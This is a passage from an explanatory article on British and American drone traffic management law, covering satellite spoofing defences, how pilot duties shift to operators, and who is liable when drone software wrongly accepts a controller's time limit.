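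A different kind of sensor gives better protection. The cross-check that Bhattacharyya and colleagues modelled would flag a false satellite position if it differed from the laser and inertial positions by more than the threshold, but would miss smaller shifts. Radar or ground transmitters could give the supplier a position that doesn't depend on satellites. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have also provided an operational service that lets suitable receivers check that navigation data is genuine, but an attacker can still rebroadcast real signals with a delay.

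British criminal law doesn't fully cover such attacks. In April 2025 the Law Commission provisionally concluded that the existing offences of interfering with air navigation were adequate for drone traffic management, and the CAA agreed. The Law Commission changed its position in the final report after a consultee warned of "new vectors for interference and manipulation". It now recommends making clear that the offences cover interference with signals and data, and the deliberate use of an automated system to send false information. Hijacking currently requires the offender to be on board the aircraft, and the Law Commission recommends extending the offence to people who seize control through the aircraft's computers.

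### Duties that used to belong to a pilot

In 2024, the Law Commission asked what should happen to duties that the law gives to a person, such as a pilot, when software does the work. It also asked how to allocate civil and criminal responsibility when a person and a system share a task. It left policymakers to decide whether more autonomy is desirable.

The Law Commission's answers depend on whether anyone can intervene in the flight. It provisionally proposed keeping the current definition of a remote pilot, most consultees agreed, and its final report of May 2026 recommends doing so. Under that definition, someone who watches many drones and steps in only when something goes wrong is still their remote pilot. The commissioners considered a separate legal role of "flight supervisor" for such people but found it too hard to distinguish from the existing one. If the regulator allows drones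 to switch between remotely piloted and autonomous flight, the commissioners want the rules to state who is responsible before, during and after each switch.

When nobody can intervene in a flight, most of the pilot's duties should move to the operator. For flights in the specific category, present rules require the operator of an autonomous drone to allocate the duties that a remote pilot would have, including keeping to the authorised limits and avoiding collisions. The commissioners doubt that operators could do this in practice, since nobody could carry out those duties during the flight. They recommend requiring the operator to use a drone that can comply with its limits and avoid crewed aircraft by itself. They would also make flight data recorders compulsory for autonomous drones.

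Software will also perform some duties that now fall on controllers. Some airspace classes require continuous voice contact between aircraft and the ground, and Bird & Bird point out that this presumes human controllers and pilots. The final report recommends a certification system designed for drone traffic management suppliers. It would be an offence to provide their services with unapproved equipment, and smaller breaches would bring graduated penalties. Suppliers would need to be able to cover their liabilities, and those that rely on one another's services would need to agree how to divide liability. The CAA also wanted the review to consider how a duty of care, which controllers already have, would apply to suppliers.

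The software company D-RisQ told the commissioners that safety should not depend on suppliers at all. It argued that ground systems will eventually lose power, so an autonomous aircraft has to keep itself safe, and that dividing the job makes it hard to decide who was at fault. The objection is sound for collision avoidance but weaker for permission, because a drone can't detect on its own that a controller has just promised its block of airspace to a helicopter.

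The Government's interim response to the final report was due by about 20 November 2026, and its full response is due by May 2027.

### The American proposal

The FAA's proposed Part 108 covers drones of up to 1,320 lb (about 600 kg), including payload, flying beyond the pilot's sight at up to 400 ft, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). It would move responsibility from an individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would be in charge of the operator's overall safety, and a flight coordinator would watch flights and intervene if needed. Neither would need a pilot's licence. The manufacturer would declare that the drone meets accepted standards. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, explains that a companion rule, Part 146, would certify the automated data services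 that keep flights apart. The final rule could differ, and AVweb reports that it is still under government review.

| | Britain, with a remote pilot | Britain, autonomous flight (as recommended) | United States (Part 108 as proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must see that the flight keeps its limits | The remote pilot | The operator, by choosing a drone that can keep them | The operator |
| Who can intervene | The remote pilot | Nobody | The flight coordinator |
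| Who approves the traffic management supplier | The CAA (as recommended) | The CAA (as recommended) | The FAA |

### Who answers for a false "can comply"?

Suppose the survey drone's software accepts the controller's 12-minute limit and then flies all ten legs, which take 810 seconds. At 10:12 the drone is still 90 seconds from landing. The controller has relied on the drone's reply and cleared a helicopter through the block. At 120 knots the helicopter covers 5.6 km in those 90 seconds, so it may arrive while the drone is still there.

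British law treats a person who could have intervened as the remote pilot, who had to keep to the limits. This can be harsh. A pilot who first hears of the problem at 10:12 can't fix it, because the drone needs up to a minute to get home. The pilot could have prevented it only by comparing the plan with the limits before the software replied, and with 20 drones to watch, may never have seen the offer. An operator who wants software to accept limits should therefore have to either show the pilot any doubtful acceptance in time to refuse it or stop counting the pilot as a safeguard.

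If nobody could intervene, the question under the recommended rule would be whether the operator used a drone that can comply with its limits. The drone could have complied by flying seven legs or by declining the offer. The operator might argue that it met the requirement and that this was an isolated error, while a prosecutor might answer that a drone that accepts impossible limits can't comply in any useful sense. The final report's summary doesn't settle this, but a regulator could by specifying how often a drone may wrongly accept limits and what evidence the operator must keep.

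Under the proposed Part 108, the FAA would first examine the operator's responsibility. It could then ask whether the manufacturer's declaration was accurate, whether the flight coordinator had a real chance to act, and whether a certified data service had missed the overrun. The rule covers safety and leaves compensation mostly to state law.

In Britain, compensation depends partly on where the damage occurs. If a drone falls on a house, the drone's owner, or a company that leases it long term, has to pay even if nobody proves fault. This rule covers only damage on the ground, so the owner of a helicopter damaged in flight would probably have to prove negligence or claim against the drone's maker for a defective product. The Law Commission is separately reviewing product liability, partly because present law doesn't fit AI and automation well.

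The cause of the false reply also affects who ultimately pays. If the software ignored the return flight, the maker looks responsible. If the operator had switched off the time margin to fit in more surveys, the operator does. If a supplier changed 10:12 to 10:15 while converting the message, the drone complied with the limits it received and the fault lies with the supplier. Investigators could tell these cases apart only if the controller's offer, the drone's reply and the inputs to its calculation all survive, with signatures showing that nobody has altered them. The recommended flight recorders would help, but one that stores only positions and speeds would not show why the drone accepted the offer.
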